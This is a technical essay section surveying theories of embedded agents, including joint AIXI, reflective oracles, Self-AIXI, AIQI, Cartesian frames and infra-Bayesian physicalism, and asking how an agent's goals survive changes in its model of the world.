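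Adding the missing behaviour to the list doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues show with a two-player example. Each player has a list of strategies that the other might use and works out the best response. If Alice's best response isn't on Bob's list, he can add it. This changes his beliefs, so his best response may become a strategy that isn't on Alice's list. If she adds that, her best response may change too. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses of any player who assumes the other's strategy is in that class.

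### One distribution for actions and percepts

The most direct remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail until Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, did so. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats its history as one long string of alternating actions and percepts (observations and rewards). It predicts the whole string with a single universal distribution ξ. After a history *h* and an action *a*, the probability of a percept *e* is

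$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi(hae)}{\xi(ha)} .$$

In AIXI, actions are inputs to the hypotheses, so they give no evidence about which hypothesis is correct. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight whenever it predicts the agent's own action well.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea on an environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI learns this rule easily. If the environment has a prior weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's mixture always gives the true sequence of rewards a probability of at least 1/1,024. So it can give the correct reward a probability below 1/2 at most ten times, because each such mistake at least halves the probability of the sequence. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's distribution never settles on the rule. Infinitely often, its probability for the correct reward is below 1 by at least some fixed amount, so the probability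 of the whole reward sequence falls to zero.

The proof uses a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. An adversary looks at the distribution's predictions and chooses each action to disrupt them. No computable sequence of actions has this effect, but it is still surprising that the distribution can fail to detect an obvious rule.

This happens because some programs in a universal distribution print part of a history and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. For example, the distribution might give 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.399 to no percept. Normalising divides each percept's probability by the total, 0.601, which raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.998.

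Wyeth and Hutter prove that normalisation restores learning in every deterministic environment on AIXI's list. Whatever actions the agent takes, the normalised probability of the correct percept approaches 1. The original distribution therefore failed in the copying environment because it assigned too much probability to no reward coming, not because it favoured the wrong reward. The question is still open for environments that involve chance, and they doubt that normalisation is enough there.

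In the negative result, an adversary picks the actions, whereas joint AIXI would pick its own. If joint AIXI always chose 1 in the copying environment, its history would be computable and it would learn to predict that history. But nobody has proved that it would choose this way, or that it learns to behave well in reasonable environments generally. The usual theorems about learning don't apply to the histories it produces, because its choices come from a process harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

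Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant that would pass the copying test. It extracts from each hypothesis a prediction of percepts given actions, then weights the hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. The resulting mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI would give it.

A joint model can also leave out information that an agent needs for planning. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* defines the states of such a model by grouping histories that imply the same probabilities for all future actions and observations. The model takes no actions as input and describes only what the agent and its environment actually do together. If the agent always opens the right-hand door, the model needs no state for what is behind the left one, even though the agent may need that information to choose between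 them.

### Oracles that sometimes toss a coin

Putnam's argument needs a predictor that gives a definite answer, which the program can then contradict. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid it with an oracle that may answer at random. It answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle and toss coins. A question consists of a machine *M* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. For a machine that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the rule is:

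- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is less than *p*, the oracle answers 0.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, at random.

Now consider a machine that asks whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The table shows what happens for different ways the oracle might behave:

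| Chance that the oracle answers 1 | Chance that the machine outputs 1 | Answer that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the middle row is consistent, so the oracle has to answer by flipping a fair coin. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the only case where the rule permits a random answer. If the machine asked about 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3.

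Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow the rule for all machines at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by switching alone.

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose that action 0 pays $20, which has a utility of 1, and action 1 pays $15, which has a utility of 0.75. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

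$$\frac{u(\text{action 1})-u(\text{action 0})+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375,$$

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0. The method works even if the payoffs depend on other agents who consult the same oracle, because nobody has to simulate anybody.

In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two agents that use the oracle will each play heads half the time, because any other pattern would give one of them a single best move, which the other could exploit. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium in other games too. Classical game theory starts from a list of the players, but here the players are ordinary parts of a world program.

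### Bayesian players who can predict each other

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to build a large class of environments in which Bayesian players have a grain of truth, meaning that they assign nonzero prior probability to their opponents' actual strategies.

Their class consists of all environments that a machine with access to the oracle can generate. If a machine might run forever without output, the oracle's answers assign the missing probability to actual outputs, so every hypothesis becomes a proper probability distribution. A machine can also use the oracle to find any of these probabilities as precisely as it likes, because each question halves the range of possible values. The class therefore contains its own universal predictor, and a machine with the oracle can work out the best actions according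 to that predictor. An environment that contains other Bayesian agents of equal power is also in the class, so the regress between Alice and Bob does not arise.

Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can make guesses at their answers that eventually converge. Nobody has shown that AIXI itself is limit-computable, only that versions accepting actions slightly worse than the best are.

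The 2016 proof covered oracles for machines that output single bits. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any finite set of symbols, so one oracle can serve players with different actions. The paper also proved that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, which filled a gap in the earlier work. If the players don't know the game, they can converge by Thompson sampling, in which a player picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. This works even if the players don't know at first that they have opponents.

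Earlier work had suggested that such results were impossible. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered matching pennies with small random changes to the payoffs. A rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same value, which they almost never do after a random change. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because their class is countable, which rules out changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two moves exactly equal in value.

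The most doubtful assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. When two drivers approach each other, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and different reflective oracles correspond to different equilibria, so drivers with different oracles could crash. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for players in general, though it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

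Reflective oracles also help with the copying environment. Kusum compares the universal predictor for oracle machines with a hybrid hypothesis, which predicts rewards by the copying rule and takes its forecasts of actions from the universal predictor. A machine with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor can't do much worse than the hybrid. The two make the same forecasts of actions, so any difference in their performance comes from the rewards. If the hybrid takes 50 bits to describe, including some fixed overhead, the predictor can assign the correct reward a probability below 1/2 at most 50 times, however the agent chooses its actions. Kusum proves that the predictor also learns rules that involve chance, which is still an open problem for the normalised distribution. An agent could therefore learn a rule about one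 part of its world without having a correct model of the rest.

### Agents that predict their own policy

Reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses these oracles, still plans by searching through all its possible futures. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces most of this search with a prediction of its own behavior. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would receive if it then behaved as it expects to, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

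Suppose such an agent can pull a lever for a reward of 0.5, or enter a room where pressing a button yields 1. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that it would press the button, it pulls the lever. Once inside the room, it would in fact press the button, because that is then the best single step. When its self-model correctly predicts this, it starts to prefer the room. But if it always pulls the lever, it may never learn how it behaves in the room.

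Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. They assumed that its hypotheses about itself included its actual policy, but did not construct a class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues and, independently, Meulemans and colleagues constructed one with a reflective oracle. The result still depended on an awkward assumption about situations the agent rarely meets, like the room. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed this assumption by having Self-AIXI sometimes act at random, so that it occasionally enters the room. They prove that its performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible.

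Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment. It uses its record of past actions, percepts and totals to predict the total reward that will follow each available action, with later rewards counting for less. It then takes the action with the highest predicted total, apart from a small share of random moves. Its future choices affect the total, so it too needs hypotheses that cover its own behaviour, and a reflective oracle can supply them. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI also comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no deterministic agent, AIXI included, can guarantee this for margins below 1/4.

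### Agents inside the universe they predict

Self-AIXI models both itself and its environment, but it keeps the two models separate. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone much further with their space-time embedded intelligence, which places the agent inside the computation of its universe. In their most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

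Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, the theory that Meulemans and colleagues published in November 2025, is less radical. Its hypotheses are what they call universes. A universe λ gives a probability to every history of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together, including any other agents and how they learn. The agent's predictor ρ is a mixture of universes with weights *w*. When the agent takes action *a* after history *h*, the weights change to

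$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)} ,$$

and they change again in the same way when it sees the next percept. Joint AIXI updates on its own actions too, but Meulemans and colleagues choose their class of universes so that it includes the one the agent is really in.

The agent chooses the policy that earns the most reward according to ρ's predictions of percepts given actions. This makes it an evidential decision-maker, which treats its own choice as evidence about the world, whereas a causal decision-maker would update only on percepts.

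The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates 90% of the time, and in the other, each cooperates 10% of the time.

| | Chance that the other player cooperates | Expected payoff |
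|---|---|---|
| Evidential, cooperate | 0.82 | 2.46 |
| Evidential, defect | 0.18 | 1.72 |
| Causal, cooperate | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Causal, defect | 0.5 | 3 |

An agent that updates on its own action cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that it lives in the cooperative universe. But this effect depends on how unsure the agent is about itself. If it were already 99% sure of the cooperative universe, defecting would yield about 4.3 and cooperating 2.7. Self-uncertainty doesn't matter when the agent faces an exact copy, because the copy's move matches the agent's however well the agent knows itself.

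Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have good reasons to expect others to resemble them. Several AI systems may be copies of one model, and agents with similar tasks may arrive at similar solutions. A prior that favours short descriptions also leads agents to expect this resemblance. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it needs little more for both, while a universe with two unrelated agents needs about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

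The theory replaces the Nash equilibrium with two new concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour relates to others'. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given how similar the agents really are. If each agent has a grain of truth, their play comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but it approaches an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

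To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself, so it can predict agents that rely on the same predictor.

These agents are embedded in a limited sense. They model their actions as part of the world, but when they search for the best response, they replace this self-model with whatever policy they are considering. If a hammer is about to destroy an agent's arm, its self-model may predict that it will never grasp anything again. Yet when the agent plans over its whole future, it still treats every later grasp as a free choice. It can infer from its predicted percepts that grasping will achieve nothing, but not that it will no longer be choosing.

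### What these agents can want

Every agent in these theories that has hypotheses gets them from a class its designers fixed in advance. The theory's definition of the agent's goal therefore mostly determines what happens when the agent learns that it lives in a world made of quarks.

| Theory | Hypotheses | Goal defined on | Change of ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Distributions over actions and percepts | Rewards | Does not affect the goal |
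| Fallenstein and colleagues' agents | World programs that use the oracle | Outcomes that the programs report | Assumed away |
| Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI | Oracle machines for the environment; Self-AIXI also has a class of policies | Rewards | Does not affect the goal |
| AIQI | Predictors of total reward | Rewards | Does not affect the goal |
| Space-time embedded intelligence, extreme version | None required, since the agent can be any collection of bits | Not determined by the bits | Possible, but the theory has no terms for it |
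| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Universes | Rewards | Does not affect the goal |

Like AIXI, most of the theories handle new physics by including it in their hypotheses from the start and defining the goal only in terms of reward. AIQI is the extreme case because it never represents anything that could be a diamond, so a goal about diamonds can't be stated in its terms.

Fallenstein and colleagues' original agent is the exception. Its utility function is a table of outcomes, which can be anything, including numbers of diamonds. But they assume that every world program outputs the outcome in the table's terms, so a program that simulates quarks would have to include its own procedure for counting diamonds.

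If such an agent also learned from percepts, it would never face an ontological crisis, but only because its prior would determine what counts as a diamond. Suppose two programs simulate the same physics, but one counts every carbon atom in a diamond while the other leaves out carbon-14. If the extra check makes the second program 10 bits longer, a length-based prior favours the first by about 1,000 to 1. No observation can change that ratio, because both programs predict the same percepts.

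The agents in these theories also have unlimited computing power. The theories deal with copies and parts of self-reference, two of the features that Demski and Garrabrant listed, but not with the agent's small size. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. In practice, an agent could approximate a limit-computable oracle by stopping the calculation early, but it would then have considered only some of its hypotheses and might meet the others later as new ideas.

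Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies what happens when a planning agent uses a learned approximation of a universal predictor, leaving self-prediction aside. Let η be the approximation's average excess loss in training, in bits per episode. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's plans make a situation more common than it was in training. For a world whose shortest description takes *K* bits, the extra prediction error can be of the order of

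$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K} .$$

With η = 0.01 and κ = 5, this is 0.4 for a 3-bit world and more than 50,000 for a 20-bit one. Suwandi proves that the error can grow this fast for infinitely many computable worlds. The penalty for a rare world applies only once the agent's observations begin to reveal which world it is in. A diamond-maker trained mostly on worlds of indivisible atoms might therefore predict well until its first experiments in nuclear physics, then predict badly just when it had to decide what to do about isotopes.

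## Frameworks without a fixed boundary between agent and world

Nearly all the universal agents based on AIXI start with a fixed list of actions and percepts. Someone has to decide which events count as the agent's actions and which as its percepts before the agent has learned any physics. But an agent that revises its categories may also need to revise the ones that describe itself. In the theory of Cartesian frames, the boundary between agent and environment is one of many ways to divide the same world. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses contain no such boundary, and the agent has to locate itself in the world.

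### What an agent can control and observe

A Cartesian frame describes an agent by its options. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines one over a set *W* of possible worlds as

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot : A\times E\to W .$$

*A* contains the agent's options, *E* contains the environment's, and the dot stands for a rule that gives the world resulting from each pair. The frame of a walker who decides about an umbrella without knowing the weather has two rows and two columns:

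| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |
| Leave it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |

The walker can ensure a property if some row has it in every column, and can prevent it if some row lacks it in every column. An agent controls a property if it can do both. The walker controls whether they have an umbrella, but not whether it rains, because each row contains a wet world and a dry one.

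An agent observes a property if it can make its choice depend on that property. More exactly, for any two of its options, it must also have an option that leads to the same world as the first wherever the property holds, and to the same world as the second wherever it doesn't. The walker can't observe rain, because no option combines taking an umbrella in the rain with leaving it behind in dry weather. A walker who can see the weather has two more options, taking the umbrella only if it rains and taking it only if it stays dry, and so can observe rain.

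Garrabrant proves that in any frame with at least one column, the agent cannot observe a property that it controls. If the walker could observe whether they have an umbrella, they would have the option of leaving the umbrella if they have it and taking it if they don't, and no world could result from that. An agent with only one option observes everything and controls nothing. Garrabrant accepts this odd use of "observe" in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* because the closest thing to an input in the theory is a fact that choices can depend on, and such an agent satisfies the definition trivially.

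A frame can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. Suppose a third column represents a meteor that strikes before the walker is born. Every row then contains the meteor world, so the walker no longer controls anything, though they can still ensure that there is either an umbrella or a meteor.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

Suppose that the walker has to look out of the window to learn the weather, and that a finer description of the world records whether they looked:

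| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take it without looking | Umbrella, didn't look | Umbrella, didn't look |
| Leave it without looking | No umbrella, didn't look | No umbrella, didn't look |
| Look, and take it only if it rains | Umbrella, looked | No umbrella, looked |
| Look, and take it only if it is dry | No umbrella, looked | Umbrella, looked |

A map *p* from fine worlds to coarse ones turns a fine frame into a coarse one by replacing each world *w* in the table with *p*(*w*). Here *p* deletes the information about looking, and the walker observes rain in the coarse frame but not in the fine one. Observing rain in the fine frame would require an option that matches the first row in the rain and the second row in dry weather, so the walker would have to respond to the weather without having looked.

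*Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives a similar example, in which a computer heats up when it works out whether a number is prime. The essay proves rules for any property that both descriptions can express. The agent controls the property in both descriptions or in neither. If the agent observes the property in the fine description, it also observes it in the coarse one, but it may observe the property in the coarse description without observing it in the fine one.

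A finer description can therefore take away an observation. This fits poorly with theories such as AIXI and de Blanc's, which treat percepts as the one part of an ontology that never changes. But the loss depends on a strict definition of observing. The walker can still decide whether to take the umbrella based on the weather, and a walker who always looked first would observe rain in both descriptions.

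Coarsening can also remove distinctions between possible environments. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) describe an agent who can ask for chocolate or not. The fruit on offer is either apples or oranges, and there may or may not be chocolate, so the table has four columns, one for each possible environment. If the agent likes both fruits equally and the description records only its enjoyment, the columns for apples and oranges become identical and the table can be reduced to two columns. An agent that kept only the smaller table and later came to prefer apples would need a distinction that the table no longer contains.

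Refinement has to go in this harder direction, from coarse to fine. Each fine world belongs to one coarse world, but a coarse world with a diamond in it could contain either isotope. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by letting the environment choose the missing details. Applied to the diamond-maker, their construction gives this frame:

| | The carbon is carbon-12 | The carbon is carbon-14 |
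|---|---|---|
| Make a diamond | Carbon-12 diamond | Carbon-14 diamond |
| Make nothing | No diamond | No diamond |

If we delete the isotopes, we get the old frame back with a duplicate column. The agent controls whether there is a diamond but not which isotope it contains. That assumption is a reasonable default for a newly discovered distinction, but it is wrong for an agent that can manufacture isotopes, and the old frame doesn't show which case applies. Someone also has to supply the list of fine worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and utilities for later work, so their theory can represent a refinement but doesn't determine what the agent should believe or want afterward.

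A new option is easier to add. In another of their examples, a driver who knows of a seaside road and a highway discovers a third road, which adds a row to the table. The driver's old frame is identical to that of someone who knew of all three roads but had committed not to take the third. The theory therefore represents unawareness and commitment in the same way, although only the unaware driver has something to discover.

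### Where the agent ends

The same set of worlds can contain different agents. If two teammates have two options each and their opponent has three, the team's frame has four rows and three columns. One teammate's frame has two rows and six columns, because the other teammate now belongs to the environment. Both tables contain the same twelve entries. Garrabrant and colleagues call the single teammate a subagent of the team. They prove that we can always get from an agent to its subagent in two steps, first committing the agent to some of its options and then moving some of its choices into the environment.

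Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference. To decide, we have to choose a boundary between the system and its surroundings, a set of causal variables for judging whether the system causes its own actions, a principle for telling whether it is pursuing a goal, and a standard for which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. For example, if we draw the boundary around a thermostat alone, the heater is part of its environment, but if we include the heater, heating the room is something the system does.

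*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That conclusion seems too strong. An object's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet everyone who uses the same frame measures the same speed. The paper instead divides systems into three classes by how they process information from outside, and attributes agency only to the highest class. But this also requires a boundary to determine what counts as outside.

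The choice of boundary affects goals about agents. If people merged into group minds, as Wei Dai imagined, an agent that wanted to help each person would have to decide where one person ends and another begins.

### What a joint model contains

An agent could avoid choosing a boundary by modelling itself and its environment together. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* compares such a joint model with an environment model, which predicts observations from actions, and an agent model, which predicts actions from observations. In the paper's example of a small controller, the full environment model has infinitely many states, but the joint model needs only five.

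The paper proves that the joint model always determines an environment model restricted to the actions the agent actually takes. Each state of the joint model corresponds to one state of the restricted model, which needs at most one additional state, the catch-all. The same holds if the agent and environment swap roles. The joint model does not generally determine the full environment model.

The comparison matters to designers looking for a representation of diamonds in a learned model. They need to know whether a state they have found belongs to a model of the environment, the agent or both, because a state that predicts the agent's next move well may contain no information about diamonds.

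### Hypotheses that leave something open

Unlike Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism has probabilities, but its hypotheses can be incomplete. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, told the AXRP podcast in 2021 that the theory is meant for cases where realizability fails, meaning that the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment.

A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, though the formal version also allows distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose an agent watches two lamps. The first alternates between on and off, while a process too complicated for the agent to model controls the second. The agent can adopt the hypothesis that the first lamp alternates and the second might do anything. This hypothesis contains a distribution for every possible behaviour of the second lamp, including the true one, which the agent could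 not have written down.

No distribution in the set counts as more likely than another, so the agent judges each act by its worst expected result. Suppose a bet on the first lamp is sure to win 3, and a bet on the second wins 10 if the lamp is on and nothing otherwise. Their worst expected results are 3 and 0, so the agent takes the first bet. Since the true distribution is in the set, the agent will get at least the worst expected result on average. The disadvantage is pessimism. If this set is the agent's only hypothesis, it will refuse the second bet even after the second lamp has been on every night for a year.

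### Naturalized induction

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use these sets to address naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. The laws of physics do not single out any observer, so AIXI's hypotheses need bridge rules as well as laws. These rules translate physical states into percepts, and actions into physical changes.

Bridge rules make hypotheses longer. Kosoy and Appel argue that this is a problem because learning to act can be much slower than learning to predict. A defender of AIXI could point out that it can learn a 1,000-bit rule while making only about 1,000 bits' worth of bad predictions. But a ten-digit password takes only about 33 bits to describe, and an agent that has to guess it needs about five billion attempts on average.

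Bridge rules also give the agent's own senses too much importance. For AIXI, "every pixel is black" is a very simple event. If adding that the laws of physics change after this event takes 10 more bits, the resulting hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. No observation before the camera goes dark can lower that ratio, yet covering a camera should not change the laws of physics. Describing a camera in terms of particles is extremely complicated, so a law that referred to one in those terms would have almost no weight.

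AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count that existence as evidence for a theory of its origins, such as evolution.

Kosoy and Appel's physicalist hypotheses have no bridge rules. Each is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the results of programs, and different hypotheses can use different sets of physical states. One of the programs is the agent's own source code. The agent locates itself by working out which inputs the world is running that code on.

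AIXI's prior includes every computable way of predicting percepts, so AIXI might be able to learn to reason like a physicalist. Kosoy and Appel reply that a prior that imitated a physicalist agent would have to contain that agent's source code. They argue that a highly intelligent agent of AIXI's kind would give such a prior little weight and need a great deal of data to adopt it.

### Which programs the world is running

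To find its own code in a physical hypothesis, the agent needs to know what it means for the world to run a program. The world runs a program if the physical facts are compatible with only one result of that program. *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* illustrates this with 7 × 9. If nobody has ever worked out this product and nothing in the world depends on it, the physical facts don't determine the answer. Once a calculator displays the answer, the facts are compatible only with 63.

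The bridge transform makes this exact. Let γ be a list of results for all the programs that matter, let α be the set of such lists that the physical facts leave open, and let φ be the physical state. The transform turns a hypothesis Ξ about γ and φ into a hypothesis about all three. A distribution ω over the three belongs to the result if γ is always in α and

$$\mathrm{pr}\,\chi_\alpha\,s_*\,\omega\in\Xi\qquad\text{for every function } s \text{ from lists to lists.}$$

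This is easiest to read from the right. The function *s* replaces the results of programs with other results, χ<sub>α</sub> discards any case where the new list is not in α, and pr removes α from the description. The original hypothesis must allow whatever remains. So we can change any result without contradicting the hypothesis, as long as the physical facts leave that result open.

Suppose the only candidates for 7 × 9 are 63 and 42. We can test whether the physical facts leave the answer open by replacing 63 with 42, first for a calculator that displays the product and then for a stone:

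| Physical state | Proposed description | After replacing 63 with 42 | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator shows 63 | The answer is open | The answer is 42, but the calculator shows 63 | Fails |
| The calculator shows 63 | Only 63 is possible | Discarded, because 42 is not open | Passes |
| There is a stone | The answer is open | The answer is 42 and there is a stone | Passes |
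| There is a stone | Only 63 is possible | Discarded, because 42 is not open | Passes |

The calculator must therefore be running the program, while the stone may or may not be. The example works only if the hypothesis treats the answer as completely unknown. If the agent gave 63 and 42 a 50% chance each, the replacement would move all the probability to 42, which the hypothesis does not allow. The stone would then also fail the test for an open answer, and the agent would conclude that the stone was multiplying. The theory needs sets of distributions to avoid this conclusion.

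The world can also depend only partly on a program. Suppose a light is green with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and 0.3 if it outputs 0, and is red otherwise. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for green and 0.1 for red, a total of 0.4. A result of Kosoy and Appel then implies that the chance that the world is not running the program is at most 0.4.

### Diamonds as computations

A physicalist agent's goal is a loss function, which gives worse outcomes higher numbers. It depends on the results of programs and on which programs the world is running, so it never refers to a hypothesis's physical states. It also doesn't depend on the agent's sensors, so Emmy would not need to translate her goal if she swapped her camera for an infrared one.

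Kosoy and Appel define a goal about diamonds by starting with a theory of physics that can describe diamonds and a program that simulates how a world evolves under it. A diamond exists if the real world is running the part of the simulation that contains one. The designer could use classical physics or a simple form of quantum mechanics. The resulting definitions of a diamond might agree in our universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They don't yet know how to handle a theory that involves chance.

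They also prove theorems about refinement. If the agent moves to a richer set of physical states, such as from everyday objects to atoms, the new hypothesis may imply that the world is running additional programs, but it never contradicts what the old one implied. If the agent could fill in the extra detail from the coarse state without running any more programs, its beliefs about programs stay the same. So if chance alone determines which isotope each carbon atom is, learning about isotopes doesn't affect a goal defined by a program that doesn't depend on them.

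This lets a diamond-maker keep its goal through a refinement, but only because its designers settled the meaning of "diamond" beforehand. If their program doesn't distinguish isotopes, the goal can't either. It is also less clear what happens if the old theory is false rather than just coarse. The chemistry of 1900 treats atoms as indivisible, but carbon-14 decays into nitrogen, so a world with carbon-14 doesn't follow any history that the theory permits. Kosoy and Appel allow a theory to leave some behaviour unspecified, but the diamond-maker's designers would have to leave gaps in the right places.

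### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform can show that the world is running a program but, as with the stone, never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because a closer look might always reveal another computation. This restricts what an agent can want. Suppose an agent has a loss of 10 if the world runs a program that simulates someone in pain, and 0 otherwise. The agent can't rule out that the program is already running, and it judges every act by the worst case. Every act therefore has an expected loss of 10, so the agent has no reason to prevent the pain.

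Goals must therefore obey what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, death must be the worst possible outcome, and creating another copy of itself can never do harm. If it has several copies, only the best-off one counts. Kosoy and Appel call this requirement odd, because people can imagine worlds they consider worse than nothing.

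They offered four responses, which they listed roughly from most to least plausible:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make us so, and we may need a separate theory of such agents.
- The mathematics may be wrong.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over a terrible life might reflect a belief in some chance of an afterlife.
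- We may have to accept the principle, strange as it is.

Even if the first response explains why human goals break the principle, a machine built to serve those goals would still have to represent them. The third doesn't address the problem, since someone can prefer death to torture without expecting an afterlife. Kosoy and Appel also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice, because a machine that obeyed it would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something worse, a choice it would face only after something else had already gone badly wrong.

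*Non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* presents Kosoy's later revision of the mathematics. A conservative bridge transform starts from the descriptions in which the world runs as few programs as the hypothesis permits. Under this transform, the stone would not count as multiplying 7 by 9. A hypothesis can now rule out that the world is running a program, so an agent can have a reason to prevent pain, and a selfish agent can care about all its copies. The agent still can't be certain of a program's exact result unless the world is running that program.

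The revision creates a problem when an agent changes its ontology. Suppose a coarse description contains only a closed box, and a finer one adds that the box contains a calculator displaying the product of 7 and 9. Under the original transform, the coarse description leaves open whether anything in the box is computing 7 × 9, and the finer one settles the question. Under the conservative transform, the coarse description implies that nothing in the box is computing it, and the finer one overturns that conclusion. An agent that wanted to prevent a painful computation could therefore be confident that there was none until it learned to describe the world in more detail. Kosoy and Appel had warned in their original essay that a similar repair would break the theorems about refinement, and they expected it to interfere with learning.

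Both versions depend on idealised conditions. The published proofs cover only finite sets of programs and physical states, and the agent must be able to trust its memory and its computer. The essay on the conservative transform identifies the lack of a learning theory as the largest remaining gap. Without one, there is no guarantee of how quickly a physicalist diamond-maker would discover which programs its world is running, or how many diamonds it would lose in the meantime.
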